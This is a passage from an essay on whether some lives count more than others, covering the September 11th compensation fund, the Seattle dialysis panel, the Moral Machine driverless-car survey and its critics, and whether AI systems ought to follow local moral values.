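Women spend fewer years in paid work on average, so separate tables for men and women would have given a woman's family less than the family of a man with the same age and salary. To avoid this, the fund used the men's figures for working life and wage growth for everyone. It still based awards on each person's actual earnings, so if an employer had underpaid a woman, her family's award would normally be lower as a result.

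Even so, many families took the awards as a judgement on the dead. Feinberg and colleagues describe a firefighter's widow who asked why she got less than a stockbroker's widow when her own husband had died a hero: "Why are you demeaning the value of his life?" Some other families sued because they thought the fund was illegally capping awards, and lost in two courts in 2003.

Feinberg concluded that it might be better to pay every family the same. Officials would no longer have to guess what each victim would have earned, claims would be quicker to settle, and families would have less cause to resent each other. He admitted that an equal sum would mean far more to a waiter's family than to a banker's. His own justification for the fund provides a stronger argument for equality. He thought the victims of September 11th had no better claim than those of the Oklahoma City bombing, who got no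 such fund, and defended the payments as an expression of national solidarity. If the payments express solidarity with the bereaved, it is hard to see why the families of high earners should get more.

The law professor Sebok (2004), in *The Post-September 11 Compensation of Different Victim Groups*, thought that equal payments would have made the fund much less successful. A likely reason is that sharing the same money equally would have taken about $375,000 from the average family in finance and over $4 million from the families of the eight highest earners, giving them more reason to sue. With unequal payments, nearly all families joined the fund. Feinberg proposed that a future fund with modest equal payments leave the right to sue intact. Friedman notes in *All Lives Are Precious—But Not Priceless* that when Feinberg later ran a fund for victims in Boston, he paid the families of the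 dead identical amounts.

### Judging patients in Seattle

The Seattle dialysis panel could not divide treatment equally, because half a place on the machine would have saved nobody. In *LIFE* magazine, Alexander (1962) lists the factors its seven members decided to consider: age, sex, marriage, dependants, income, net worth, education, occupation, past performance, "future potential" and emotional stability. She also reconstructs, from the members' memories, a meeting at which they had two places for five candidates, including an accountant, a chemist and an aircraft worker with six children. One member observed that if the panel wanted the greatest service to society, the accountant and the chemist had the best education. The panel chose the aircraft worker and a small-business owner with three children who was active in his church.

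In this case, the panel put a manual worker's life ahead of an accountant's, apparently because the worker's death would have left more children without a father. Alexander remarked that a man hoping to impress the panel should have many children and throw away all his money. The panel also did not settle whether it was trying to save those who could contribute most or those whose deaths would burden society most.

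Some of the members' questions were really about whether the treatment would work. Patients had to spend two nights a week on the machine and keep to a strict diet, and the labour leader on the panel wanted the person least likely to give up. He took religion and a large family as signs that someone would persist. He was estimating p, the chance of survival in the first section's decision rule, although church attendance is a dubious basis for the estimate. Counting dependants, a form of instrumental value, is also compatible with equal weights.

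Education and occupation are harder to defend as criteria. They might have predicted some future service, but the panel had no particular service in mind and no way to measure it. One member, a state official, complained that they were making life-or-death decisions almost by intuition. Social esteem could easily influence such decisions. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Questions of Life and Death* (1991), wives, people of colour, unmarried people and eccentrics did badly. The article quotes a law review's remark that the Pacific Northwest was no place for a nonconformist like Henry David Thoreau if he had bad kidneys. When a committee prefers one patient's way of life to another's and cannot name the benefit to anyone else, it is ranking the patients' worth, even if its members would not want to describe it that way.

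At their first meeting, the panel's members seriously discussed drawing straws instead of choosing patients themselves, and the surgeon nearly voted for it. A lottery would have treated the unmarried patient fairly, but it would have ignored the six children. In 1972 Congress extended Medicare, the federal health insurance programme, to people with kidney failure. With that funding, a committee no longer had to choose between them.

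### Workers who save others

Covid-19 guidance again took occupation into account, but more narrowly, by giving weight to work that would keep other people alive during the epidemic. Emanuel and colleagues would put people who do such work first, but warned against using that priority to favour the rich, the famous or the politically powerful. In December 2020 the committee that advises the US government on vaccination placed manufacturing workers in an earlier group than finance workers, partly because manufacturing had to be done on site and close to others. The workers' greater exposure to infection was a reason to protect them for their own sake, as well as for their usefulness.

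The case for this priority is strongest when the worker has a scarce skill and will be back at work before the shortage ends. A vaccine keeps a nurse on the ward, but a nurse who needs a ventilator may not recover in time to help. In the first section's example, treating the nurse scored 0.60 against 0.58 for the other patient, because her work added 0.10 to other people's chances. If there is only an even chance that she will recover in time to do that work, the addition falls to 0.05 and her score to 0.55, so the other patient should go first. New York State's 2015 ventilator guidelines gave health workers no priority, partly for this reason.

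Some people would keep the priority even then, because society owes something to those who took risks for it. This argument from reciprocity would cover a hospital cleaner as well as a surgeon. Others object that any list of essential jobs invites lobbying, and that bankers can also claim the country depends on them. That is a good reason to ask for evidence of how many people a job protects, and how soon. None of this requires believing that nurses' lives matter more, since the priority should end when the shortage does.

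### The same number in a different machine

Compensation amounts that are defensible in one setting can become a ranking of lives in another. Suppose a carmaker programs a vehicle to minimise the compensation it expects to pay after a crash, and courts award the same average amounts as the September 11th fund, $2.46 million for a death in finance and $1.35 million for the death of a cleaner. If the car must endanger one of two pedestrians, it will endanger the cleaner unless his chance of dying is more than 1.8 times the broker's. That choice supports no family and benefits no third party. The programmers entered only a table of damages, but the car gives the broker's life 1.8 times the weight of the cleaner's.

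Income-based VSLs would do the same if an engineer used them to choose whom to hit, and more severely, since at η = 1 the broker's VSL in the ventilation example is four times the worker's. Some people might welcome this result, as respondents to a large survey about driverless cars tended to spare characters of higher social status. A programmer could avoid it by giving both pedestrians equal weight in the car's steering decisions, and courts could still compensate families for lost income.

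## Whom do people say machines should save?

A car that used a table of damages to decide whom to protect would endanger the cleaner to protect the broker. Its makers might reply that the public wants something similar, and the largest survey on the subject partly supports them. In June 2016 researchers at the MIT Media Lab launched the Moral Machine, a website that asks visitors what a driverless car should do when its brakes fail and somebody will die whatever it does. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed 39.6 million of these decisions from 233 countries and territories.

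### How the Moral Machine works

Each question shows two outcomes, one in which the car stays on course and one in which it swerves. A different group of one to five characters dies in each. The visitor clicks on the outcome they prefer. This is a forced choice, meaning that the visitor cannot reject both outcomes or call them equal.

The researchers studied nine factors. Six describe the characters: whether they are humans or pets, how many there are, and their age, sex, fitness and social status. The other three describe the situation: whether the car has to swerve to save them, whether they are passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. A session has 13 crashes, two for each of the six character factors and one that the site generates at random. There are about 26 million possible crashes, so hardly anyone sees the same one twice.

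A single answer reveals little. Someone who saves a woman crossing on a green light over a man crossing on red may care about her sex or about the traffic light. The researchers separated such motives with conjoint analysis, a technique that political scientists use to find out which traits of a candidate win votes. Because the site varies the traffic lights and the car's path at random, and the researchers correct for combinations that appear more often than others, women cross legally as often as men over millions of crashes. Any remaining difference in how often users spare them must come from their sex:

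effect of an attribute = share of groups with it that users spare − share of groups without it that users spare

Suppose users saw 1,000 crashes with women on one side and men on the other, and spared the women in 600. The effect of being female would be 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. Awad and colleagues report an effect of 0.49 for youth. The crashes behind that figure always set younger characters against older ones, so the two shares add up to 1, which means users spared the younger group about three times in four.

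This effect is not a weight like those in the first section's decision rule. An effect of 0.49 could mean that every user saves the young about three times in four, or that three-quarters of users always save the young and the rest always save the old. A programmer could not work out from this number how many elderly people the users would sacrifice for one child.

### Sex and status beside age and number

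Users most strongly preferred saving humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. They had weaker preferences for saving executives over homeless people and women over men.

| Factor | Who faced whom | Preference |
|---|---|---|
| Number | A group against the same group with extra members | More lives, one of the three strongest |
| Age | Children, adults and elderly people against older or younger counterparts | The young, by 0.49 |
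| Status | Executives against homeless people | Executives, weaker but clear |
| Sex | Female characters against their male counterparts | Females, weaker than for status |
| Swerving | Staying on course against swerving | Staying on course, by 0.06 |

The sizes of these effects depend partly on the study's design. The researchers later added a few crashes where the choice was between similar groups, such as men and other men. Awad and colleagues expected that if these crashes were equally represented, the effects of age, status and sex would halve but the effect of number would not change.

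The preferences for saving more people and younger people are easier to reconcile with equal moral worth than the other two. A machine that weights everyone equally will save the larger group. If it counts years of life, it will usually save the child too. In 2017, however, a German ethics commission ruled out any distinction by age or other personal features. Saving the executive does not follow from either rule. Users may have assumed that an executive is more useful, healthier or has a family at home, but the site gave no such information.

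The experiment compared executives with homeless people, not workers with brokers. Executives and homeless people differ in wealth, housing and reputation all at once, whereas a factory worker has a job, a wage and probably a home. The results for single characters give a slight hint of how users might choose between a worker and a broker. Users spared a lone doctor more often than a lone executive, and an executive more often than a homeless person. If they had ranked people by pay alone, we would not expect doctors to rank clearly above executives, so usefulness or esteem probably counted too. Users who weigh usefulness or esteem might favour either the worker or the broker, depending on what they believe brokers do. Users also spared a lone dog more often than a lone criminal, which suggests that some of them were using their choices to reward and punish.

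Awad and colleagues say they do not endorse valuing some people above others. They argue that governments and carmakers should know what the public thinks, because people who find a car's rules repugnant won't buy it or tolerate it on the road.

### Differences between countries

Awad and colleagues grouped the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents by their patterns across the nine factors, which produced three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster consists of Latin America, France and some territories with French ties.

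Compared with the average country, preferences for saving the young and people of higher status were much weaker in the Eastern cluster and much stronger in the Southern one. Southern countries also had an unusually strong preference for saving women. A country in the Eastern cluster can still favour the executive, but by less than the average country does. Neighbouring countries in the same cluster can also differ. Japanese respondents were more likely than Chinese respondents to save pedestrians over passengers, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese prefer killing pedestrians over passengers when autonomous cars fail*.

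The researchers then looked for national characteristics that went with these preferences. They used Spearman's rho, which compares two rankings and runs from −1 (exactly opposite) through 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Across 98 countries, rho was 0.41 between income inequality and the preference for saving people of higher status. Squaring rho gives 0.17, so inequality accounts for about a sixth of the variation in how countries rank on this preference. Fortune (2018) gives the example of Colombia, a very unequal country whose respondents were more likely to have the car hit the homeless person than the executive.

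Awad and colleagues suggest two explanations. People who see inequality every day may come to treat it as normal, or a weak belief in equality may lead a country both to tolerate large gaps in income and to favour executives in a crash. The difference matters to a carmaker that wants to respect local values. If the first explanation is right, the preference for executives is partly a product of inequality, and a car that followed it would add to the disadvantages homeless people already have.

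A third possibility is that, in very unequal countries, people with the time and internet access to play a game about driverless cars are mostly well off and identify with the executive. The optional questionnaire, which 492,921 users completed, gives some evidence against this. High and low earners both favoured the executive, and income made little difference to any of the nine preferences.

### Saving women and wanting sons

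In nearly all of the 104 countries compared, users preferred to save female characters. These countries included Azerbaijan, China, India and Vietnam, where birth records show that many families select sons. The two findings are compatible because they measure different things.

A couple who select a son are choosing their own child and will live with the consequences, whereas a visitor to the Moral Machine is choosing between strangers and gains nothing either way. The site matched each female character with a male counterpart, so some of the crashes set girls against boys. But the girls were not identified as anyone's daughters, and the researchers did not vary how the characters were related to the respondent.

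The website therefore removes most of the reasons that families give for wanting sons, much as the imaginary pension did in the first section. Its users then favoured females, which is some evidence that people prefer sons largely for what sons provide. The evidence is not strong, because most users were young men and few can have been the parents or grandmothers who decide these things. The custom of rescuing women first is also compatible with a low opinion of women, since a man can believe that women need protecting and still leave the farm to his son.

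The preference for saving females was stronger in countries where women fared better (rho 0.29). Awad and colleagues measured how well women fared by combining the ratio of female to male life expectancy with the sex ratio at birth. They conclude that people treat men as more expendable where women's lives are devalued less. If that is right, whatever leads families to neglect girls also weakens the wish to save them from a car, though usually without reversing it.

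A more mundane explanation is that users may have counted years of life. Where women outlive men by a wider margin, saving a woman saves more years on average, so a user who counted years would favour women more in those countries. Few users can have had life expectancy figures in mind, but they may have noticed that widows are common. We cannot tell from the correlation alone which explanation is right, and a correlation of 0.29 leaves more than nine-tenths of the variation between countries unexplained.

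### Who answered

The users were self-selected visitors to a website that had spread on social media. About 70% were men, and most were in their twenties or thirties and had been to college. The number of users per country ranged from 101 to 448,125.

To check how much this mattered in the United States, the researchers grouped respondents by age, sex, income and education, then gave more weight to groups that were rarer on the website than in census data. The sizes of the effects hardly changed, except for the small preference for pedestrians over passengers. This suggests that imbalances in those four traits had little effect on most of the US results. However, the check assumes that people who seek out a game about fatal crashes have the same moral views as people with the same four traits who don't, and the researchers did not repeat it for the other 129 countries.

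The worldwide figures also depend on how much weight each country gets. Counting every respondent equally gives more influence to the United States, Russia, Canada, Germany and France, which supplied a disproportionate number of respondents. Counting every country equally would give Luxembourg as much influence as India, and weighting by population would let China and India dominate. Awad and colleagues consider all three options defensible but open to criticism.

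### What happens when people can choose equality

In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, the psychologists Bigman and Gray (2020) objected that the Moral Machine could hardly have detected a preference for equality, because it gave people no way to express one. They ran three studies to see what people would choose if they had that option.

In the first, 2,352 people in samples chosen to resemble the populations of the United States and Britain answered questions about how carmakers should program driverless cars. Each question dealt with one factor. Half the participants had to choose between, say, killing men to save women and killing women to save men. The other half could also choose to treat the lives of men and women equally.

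Of the people who had to choose, 87.7% saved women, but 97.9% of those who were also offered equal treatment chose it. On most other factors too, the forced answers resembled those of the Moral Machine, and equal treatment was the most popular answer when it was available. The one exception was the number of lives, where most people still wanted the car to save more.

When a question describes men and women who are otherwise identical, people have nothing else to decide by, so even a very slight preference determines the answer, like the weight of 1.01 in the first section. That is how 87.7% of people could favour women when almost nobody wants a car to do so. A large majority in a forced choice therefore shows which way people lean, but is weak evidence of how strongly. The Moral Machine is better in this respect because its users had to weigh sex against number, age and the traffic lights,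 and sex turned out to matter little.

The second study tested whether people had picked the equal option only because it did not mention killing. Bigman and Gray reworded it so that the car would decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Of 843 Americans, 92.6% wanted the car to ignore sex, 88.8% fitness and 84.7% social status. But 53.1% preferred to spare people who obeyed the law. This may be because people choose whether to cross on a red light, unlike their sex.

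In the third study, 993 Americans chose which of two cars should be allowed on the road. One considered only the situation, for example by saving more people or by staying on course. The other also considered personal features such as age, sex and status. The first car, which comes close to giving everybody equal weight, was chosen by 89.9% of participants. The result is less informative about age, because neither car suited participants who wanted to protect children but objected to considering sex and status.

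Bigman and Gray imagine that the Moral Machine had made people choose between Black and white pedestrians. The totals might well have revealed a racial bias, but nobody would conclude that the public wants racist cars. They argue that the same reasoning applies to sex and status, and this seems right. Totals from forced choices can reveal a bias that people have but would not want anyone to act on.

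The samples came from two rich Western countries, as the papers acknowledge. The studies show that the Moral Machine's method can miss a preference for equality, but not how common that preference is in India or Colombia.

### The reply, and half a million sliders

In a reply published with Bigman and Gray's comment, Awad and colleagues accepted that the method of asking affects the answers, but argued that this applied to their critics' studies too. In the first study, the word "kill" appeared in both of the unequal options but not in the equal one. They argued that a researcher could just as accurately have said that a car following the equal policy would "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people", and that fewer people would then have chosen it. When the second study used more neutral wording, support for equality fell by at least 16 percentage points on half the questions.

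The wording clearly matters, but it may not account for the whole drop, because the second study also used a different sample, an online panel of Americans. Support for treating the sexes equally fell only from 97.9% to 92.6%, so the framing objection is much weaker for sex than for some other factors.

Awad and colleagues also argue that Moral Machine users could have expressed a belief in equality by ignoring age or sex. If millions had done so, the measured effect of that attribute would have been close to zero. This is true, but an attribute is hard to ignore when it is the only difference between the two sides. A user who wants the car to ignore sex may still have to choose between two men and two women. To be neutral, they would have to toss a coin or always choose the same lane.

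The most useful part of the reply is data the team had not published before. After finishing a session, users could open a page with one slider for each factor. One slider, for instance, had a baby at one end and an elderly person at the other, and users could put it in the middle to treat both equally. The sliders usually started at the positions suggested by the user's own choices. More than 99% of the users who saw the page, 585,531 people, moved at least one slider.

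| Factor | Choosing between crashes | Surveys with an equal option | Sliders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | Strong preference for the young | About 80% equal | Most lean towards the young |
| Status | Clear preference for executives | 84.7% ignore it | Equality is the most common answer |
| Sex | Weak preference for women | 97.9% equal, or 92.6% ignore it | Equality is the most common answer |

Users' slider settings clearly contradicted their choices only on social status. Users had repeatedly saved executives over homeless people, but then most often said that status should not count. Awad and colleagues interpret this as an implicit bias that users would be unhappy to see a car act on. The finding is more convincing because the sliders started at positions that reflected users' choices. People tend to leave a slider near where they find it, which should have made their stated views look closer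 to their choices than they really were.

For a carmaker, the evidence that the public prefers to save high-status lives is poor. It rests on quick choices between executives and homeless people, and many of the same users rejected that preference minutes later when they set the sliders. Their slider answers may reflect what they think they ought to say, but people who set rules for a machine are also saying what it ought to do, and they are entitled to reject their own quick reactions.

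The disagreement about age is harder to resolve. About 80% of people chose equality when Bigman and Gray offered it, yet most people who used the sliders favoured the young. This may be partly because a slider can record a slight preference. Someone who leans a little towards the child can move it a little way from the middle, but may well choose equality when given three options. The samples also differed, and the Moral Machine's users were younger than the population.

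### Surveys since then

Other researchers have used different methods and studied different countries. *How does the method change what we measure* compared written surveys with virtual reality, in which participants experience the dilemma on the road. The number of victims influenced decisions most, followed by their age and then their sex. So the order found in the Moral Machine is not limited to judgements about cartoon figures on a website, although these participants also had to choose whom to save.

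*Delegating Moral Dilemmas in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), an online experiment in China, let some participants hand the decision to somebody else. Most did so, whoever the delegate was, apparently to escape the burden of choosing. Yet the option did not significantly change how people traded one life against another. This partly supports each side of the earlier argument. A forced choice requires decisions from people who would rather not make them, but the preferences it records are not simply a result of having no way out. Delegating also differs from asking for equal treatment, since the delegate may favour whomever they like.

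Evidence on how far cultures differ is mixed. *Regional differences in public perceptions of autonomous vehicles facing moral dilemmas* (2024) finds that judgements diverged between the United States, Hong Kong and mainland China, and suggests that different levels of collectivism may explain why. By contrast, *The global consensus on the risk management of autonomous driving* (Krügel and Uhl, 2025) finds strikingly similar preferences among almost 11,000 people in eight culturally varied countries. In every country, the great majority departed from the principle of simply minimising the chance of an accident.

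The two results may be compatible because the questions differed. Krügel and Uhl asked how a car should share out risk among road users in everyday traffic, not whom it should kill. People from different cultures may agree about how a car should drive and still disagree about whether to save a young person or an old one.

### Do cars face such choices?

Many critics think that dilemmas like these misdescribe driving. In the Moral Machine, the deaths are certain and the characters' identities are known. A real car has a fraction of a second and a blurred image. According to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026), driverless cars still fail mainly through errors in perceiving and classifying objects. A car that sometimes fails to recognise a pedestrian cannot be expected to identify that person's occupation.

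Trying to do so would also lead to more deaths. Suppose a car can save a person in a suit with probability 0.50 or a person in overalls with probability 0.58, and it chooses the person in the suit because it classifies them as a broker. Whenever that classification is wrong, the car has reduced the chance of saving someone by eight percentage points and gained nothing, even by a standard that values brokers more.

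Veljko Dubljević, who studies technology and ethics at North Carolina State University, points out in AlphaGalileo's *A New Test Can Help Driverless Cars Make ‘Moral’ Decisions* that accidents often result from ordinary, low-stakes decisions, such as whether to drive slightly over the speed limit. *Goodness behind a wheel* uses realistic traffic simulations of such decisions to examine how people judge drivers by their character and conduct as well as by the outcome.

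Awad and colleagues defend their survey by arguing that a car needs a rule for unavoidable crashes, however rare they are. They are right that it needs one, since a car with no rule will still hit someone. But "ignore who they are and brake" is also a rule, and it requires no survey of whom people prefer.

Braking does not fully solve the problem, however. Krügel and Uhl (2022), in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, argue that a driverless car distributes risk all the time, whether or not anyone intended it to. For example, a driverless car might overtake a cyclist while another car approaches. If it stays close to the cyclist, the cyclist's risk of death might be 3 in a million and the oncoming driver's 1 in a million. If it moves out a little, the cyclist's risk falls to 2 in a million and the driver's rises to 1.5 in a million. If both lives count equally, the car should move out,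 because the total risk falls from 4 to 3.5 in a million. It should stay close only if the driver's life counts more than twice as much as the cyclist's.

Nearly all overtaking manoeuvres end without harm, and no single one looks like a moral dilemma. Over 100 million of them, staying close to the cyclist would kill 300 cyclists and 100 drivers on average, while moving further out would kill 200 cyclists and 150 drivers. An engineer who set the distance to give a smooth ride would have chosen between these outcomes without comparing anyone's worth. Such choices are far more common than a brake failure in front of an executive and a homeless person, but the Moral Machine contains no questions about them.

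People have nevertheless used the Moral Machine's data and dilemmas for other purposes. Computer scientists have trained a voting system on the answers, and *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) tested language models on 10,000 such crashes to see how closely their answers matched those of human users. The forced choice is also more realistic in a hospital than on a road. When two patients need the last ventilator, the doctors can see both of them, know their age and sex and often their occupation, and have time to think. But a survey about cars may be a poor guide to what people want in hospitals, because a patient's chance of recovery matters a great deal in triage, and the Moral Machine left it out by making every death certain.

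## Does moral disagreement mean that a machine should follow local values?

A company that sells driverless cars or triage software abroad could give each country its own weights. On the Moral Machine's results, its cars would then protect an executive more strongly in Colombia than in Japan. The usual argument for doing this has three steps:

1. Societies disagree about how much some people count compared with others.
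2. There is no neutral standpoint from which anyone could rank their answers.
3. A machine should therefore apply the values of the society that uses it.

The opening claim is a form of descriptive relativism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004) defines as the view that moral disagreements between societies are deep, widespread and much more significant than any agreements. Anthropologists could in principle test this claim. The claim about standpoints leads to metaethical relativism, the view that a moral judgement is true or justified only relative to the standards of some group. The conclusion is about what designers should do, and its defenders usually appeal to tolerance, the norm that we should not interfere when people act on moral views we reject but cannot refute. Someone can hold any of these views without the others.

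### Do societies really disagree about worth?

People who behave differently may share the same values but live in different circumstances. *The Elements of Moral Philosophy*, a widely used textbook, discusses early explorers' reports that Inuit parents sometimes killed newborn babies, more often girls. Outsiders concluded that the Inuit had little respect for life, but the textbook attributes the killings to harsh living conditions. Mothers nursed for years and could carry only one small child as the family moved. So many men died hunting that if equal numbers of boys and girls had survived infancy, women would have far outnumbered men. If this explanation is right, Inuit parents valued their children much as other parents do but had worse options.

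South Korea's experience suggests that different conditions explain much son preference, since it faded once parents stopped depending on sons. But Wong (1998), in *Descriptive relativism*, gives the relativist's reply that different conditions cannot explain every moral disagreement, such as those about eating animals or sacrificing one innocent person for the sake of a hundred others.

It is hard to prove that a particular disagreement goes this deep. In 1954 the philosopher Richard Brandt reported that the Hopi of Arizona differed from white Americans in basic moral attitudes, and he did not think different factual beliefs could explain the difference. Michele Moody-Adams later objected that an outsider rarely understands how people see a situation well enough to rule out a difference in belief. The equivalent evidence about sons would come from parents who needed nothing from a son and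 would still want the boy saved first. We cannot tell from birth ratios or surveys how many such parents there are.

The dispute about brokers and workers is also partly factual, because people have different beliefs about what would happen if either group stopped working. Even if they agreed on that, they might still disagree about values, such as whether talent or effort gives someone a stronger claim to be rescued.

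### Does disagreement show that nobody is right?

J. L. Mackie argued in 1977 that the variation in moral codes is evidence that there are no moral facts. He accepted that disagreement alone proves nothing, because scientists disagree too. But Mackie thought that scientists disagree because their evidence is inadequate, whereas moral codes "reflect adherence to and participation in different ways of life". In his view, people approve of monogamy because they live in monogamous societies, and did not adopt it because they had discovered that it was right. One could say the same of families who value sons because the household depends on them. Philosophers often read Mackie's argument as an inference to the best explanation of moral disagreement, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) calls that reading questionable.

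Even if Mackie is right, his argument does not support following local values. If there are no moral facts, it is not a fact that machines ought to follow local values. The household system may explain why people believe that sons matter more, but that gives a machine no reason to act on the belief. It may even be a reason to doubt the belief, because people would have held it whether or not it was true.

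Moral realists, who think that some moral claims are true whatever anyone believes, reply to Mackie that some disagreements are only apparent and many others come from disagreement about non-moral facts. They add that self-interest and prejudice distort people's judgement. Brothers who inherit the land benefit from the belief that sons matter more, and well-paid people may like to think that pay reflects worth. Derek Parfit also argued that people have pursued secular moral reasoning for only a short time, so it is too early to give up on agreement.

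The strength of these replies depends on how many moral disagreements would remain if everyone were well informed, unbiased and reflective. Philosophers call such disagreements radical, and nobody has a reliable estimate of how common they are. But realists do not need to explain all of them away. As Enoch points out in *How is moral disagreement a problem for realism*, realism is only the view that there are some objective moral truths. It could be objectively wrong to let a girl die because of her sex even if there is no right answer about how much a broker's family should receive.

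Relativists give different accounts of what makes a moral judgement correct. Gilbert Harman holds that what a person ought to do depends on an implicit agreement with others, which gives that person reasons to act. David Wong holds that more than one morality can be true, but that human nature limits the range because a morality has to promote both cooperation and the flourishing of individuals. It is unclear exactly what this excludes, but even a relativist like Wong could reject a code that lets families neglect sick daughters, because it fails many of the individuals it governs. Two societies that compensate families differently for lost income might both fall within the range.

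The claim that there is no neutral standpoint is therefore unproven. If it were true, it would also weaken the argument, because "follow local values" is itself a moral rule that many people reject, and nobody could show that it is better than "give everyone equal weight".

### Why tolerance does not follow

*Moral relativism* (Wong, 1998) defines normative relativism as the doctrine that it is wrong to judge or interfere with people who have adopted a different morality. Metaethical relativism, the view that moral truth varies between societies, does not imply this doctrine, though many people think it does. If moral truth does vary, "people ought to be tolerant" may be true in one society and false in another. Suppose a firm comes from a society whose morality requires it to protect girls everywhere. By that society's standards, the firm ought to ignore a local ranking of sons above daughters.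 Relativism provides no further standard by which this would be a mistake.

Some psychological studies have found that relativists tend to be more tolerant, but that does not show that they have a better reason to be. Objectivists can be tolerant too. John Stuart Mill, for example, defended liberty without thinking that every way of life was equally good.

Wong tried to close the gap by adding the principle that we should not interfere with people unless we could justify the interference to them if they were rational and well informed. Relativism then matters because some societies may have no reason to accept our justification. But the argument depends heavily on this principle, which Wong derived from Kant, who was not a relativist. The principle also applies to the machine. A system that sends a girl to the back of the queue interferes with her life, so she too could ask for a justification.

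Tolerance also requires less than the argument concludes. It is a reason for outsiders not to stop people from acting on their values, but not a reason to help them do so. A firm can tolerate the choices of Vietnamese or Azerbaijani families by leaving them alone, but if it programs a ventilator system to multiply a boy's chances by 1.2, the firm itself is ranking boys above girls.

### Whose values are local?

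Suppose an Indian hospital wants its software to follow Indian values. Birth records show that some families prefer sons, but India's constitution forbids the state to discriminate by sex, and a 1994 law bans prenatal sex testing. Both the preference and the laws are Indian, so the hospital still has to choose between them.

Relatives disagree too, as when a mother presses her daughter to keep having children until she has a boy. People may also be wrong about what their neighbours want. If engineers took a community's values from a survey like the Georgian one, in which respondents said what they thought most people there wanted, they could give the machine a ranking that many members privately reject.

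Moody-Adams and Martha Nussbaum both deny that all members of a culture share a single set of values. Moody-Adams argues that members can always criticise their culture from within, and that unjust practices often survive because people choose not to know what they could easily find out. Nussbaum points out that traditions include women's protests as well as their obedience. A visitor who asks officials or fathers about their culture's values will hear only some of its members' views.

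Nussbaum also argued in 1993 that traditions can be judged by how they deal with fear, bodily appetite and the distribution of resources, which all societies face. She held that some ways of dealing with them are objectively better than others, but allowed that there may be several good ways and that the right one can depend on a community's practices. Relativists reply that these universal experiences do little to show which ways are better, since people have responded to bodily appetites with everything from asceticism to hedonism.

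A daughter who rejects the ranking is a particular problem for relativists, because if a society's basic standards determine what is right there, she seems to be wrong by definition. A relativist could reply that the authoritative standards are the ones that reasonable and well-informed members would accept, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks why only members should count. Harman's appeal to an agreement raises the question of who had bargaining power when people made it. Girls had very little when families settled the customs of inheritance and dowry.

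It is also unclear which group's values count as local. People belong to a country, a region, a religion, a class and a family, and these may have conflicting values. A financial district and a factory town in the same country might rank brokers and workers in opposite ways, so an ambulance service that covers both would have no single local ranking to apply. Someone would have to choose which group's ranking to use, and that choice can determine who gets the ambulance.

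### Power without consent

A much better argument for local values does not depend on relativism. A firm that supplies hospitals in fifty countries has power over patients who never chose it and cannot vote it out. Gabriel argues in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) that even someone who had found the true moral theory could not expect to persuade everyone by evidence and reason. Building that theory into machines would impose it on people who disagree, and with a powerful technology this could become a form of domination. An Indian doctor may believe in the equality of girls as firmly as any engineer in California and still object to the engineer deciding for her patients.

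The number of countries involved makes the objection stronger. When one health ministry sets bad priorities, people elsewhere can see the results and do something different. If a few firms supply the same model everywhere, they can repeat a mistake everywhere, with no alternative to compare it with. We also can't rely on public institutions to check. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) report in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* that the European Parliament chose models from the AI company Anthropic to provide access to its archives because the company claimed that its method made them value-aligned. Nobody had independently evaluated that claim.

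Outside designers may also misunderstand what they are correcting. An engineer who removes a priority for heads of households may not know that many of the families live entirely on the head's income. Some of the designers' own values may also be wrong, as some of their ancestors' were. Gabriel warns against tying AI too closely to present-day morality. That is as much a reason to doubt the views of a firm in San Francisco as those of a village in Haryana.

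But consent matters inside a society too. The girl at the back of the queue did not agree to the local ranking, just as the hospital did not agree to the firm's. Gabriel accepts that constraints on technology may be necessary when a practice is oppressive or harmful to life, even if the practice has widespread local support. He also denies that governing a territory gives someone the right to decide how AI is used there.

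The argument from power therefore supports local control most strongly where the people who lose under a rule could still accept it. A country could reasonably decide for itself which jobs are essential in an epidemic, or how to balance lost income against equal payments. It is much harder to see why a girl should accept a rule that lowers her chance of survival because of her sex.

A firm that disagrees with the local ranking could also refuse to supply the system. The society would remain free to build its own, and the firm would not help apply a ranking it rejects. But if only two or three firms can supply hospitals, refusal puts heavy pressure on the society to accept their terms.

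### Principles that different societies could share

Gabriel asks whether there is a fair way to choose principles for AI when people disagree about morality. One of his answers is an overlapping consensus, an idea from the political philosopher John Rawls. In such a consensus, people accept the same principle for different reasons and do not have to agree on the rest of morality. A Muslim, a Confucian and an atheist might all agree that doctors should treat the sick, though they would explain it differently.

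Such a consensus can exist within one country. American critics, for instance, have judged parole algorithms by principles their own justice system claims to follow. Gabriel thinks AI will eventually need broader agreement, because countries have conflicting ideas of justice and the technology crosses borders. His main candidate is human rights, which people defend by drawing on African, Islamic, Western and Confucian traditions.

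Under human rights standards, a sick boy and a sick girl fairly clearly have an equal claim to care. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights rules out distinctions by sex, and nearly every government, including those of China, India, Vietnam and Azerbaijan, has ratified a United Nations convention against discrimination against women. A hospital system that favoured boys would violate commitments these governments have made. It is uncertain how many of their citizens share the commitment, though, and many governments attached reservations to the convention, often about family law.

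The consensus on human rights is less helpful when a parent asks a chatbot which child's school fees to pay. Human rights mainly govern how states treat people, and Gabriel notes that it is unclear how to translate them into instructions for an artificial agent. Rights against interference have broad support but leave many decisions open, and fewer people agree on the rights to goods and services that would give more guidance.

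The Declaration also rules out distinctions by property and social origin, so an ambulance should not favour the broker. Compensation is harder, because someone who wants to replace lost income and someone who wants equal payments can both say that they are being fair. Jobin and colleagues (2019), whose study Gabriel discusses, reviewed 84 sets of AI principles and found convergence on justice and fairness but substantial disagreement about what such principles mean and how to implement them. Companies had written the largest share of the documents, and few came from Africa, South and Central America or Central Asia, so agreement on the word "fairness" is weak evidence of a global consensus.

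### Choosing without knowing who you are

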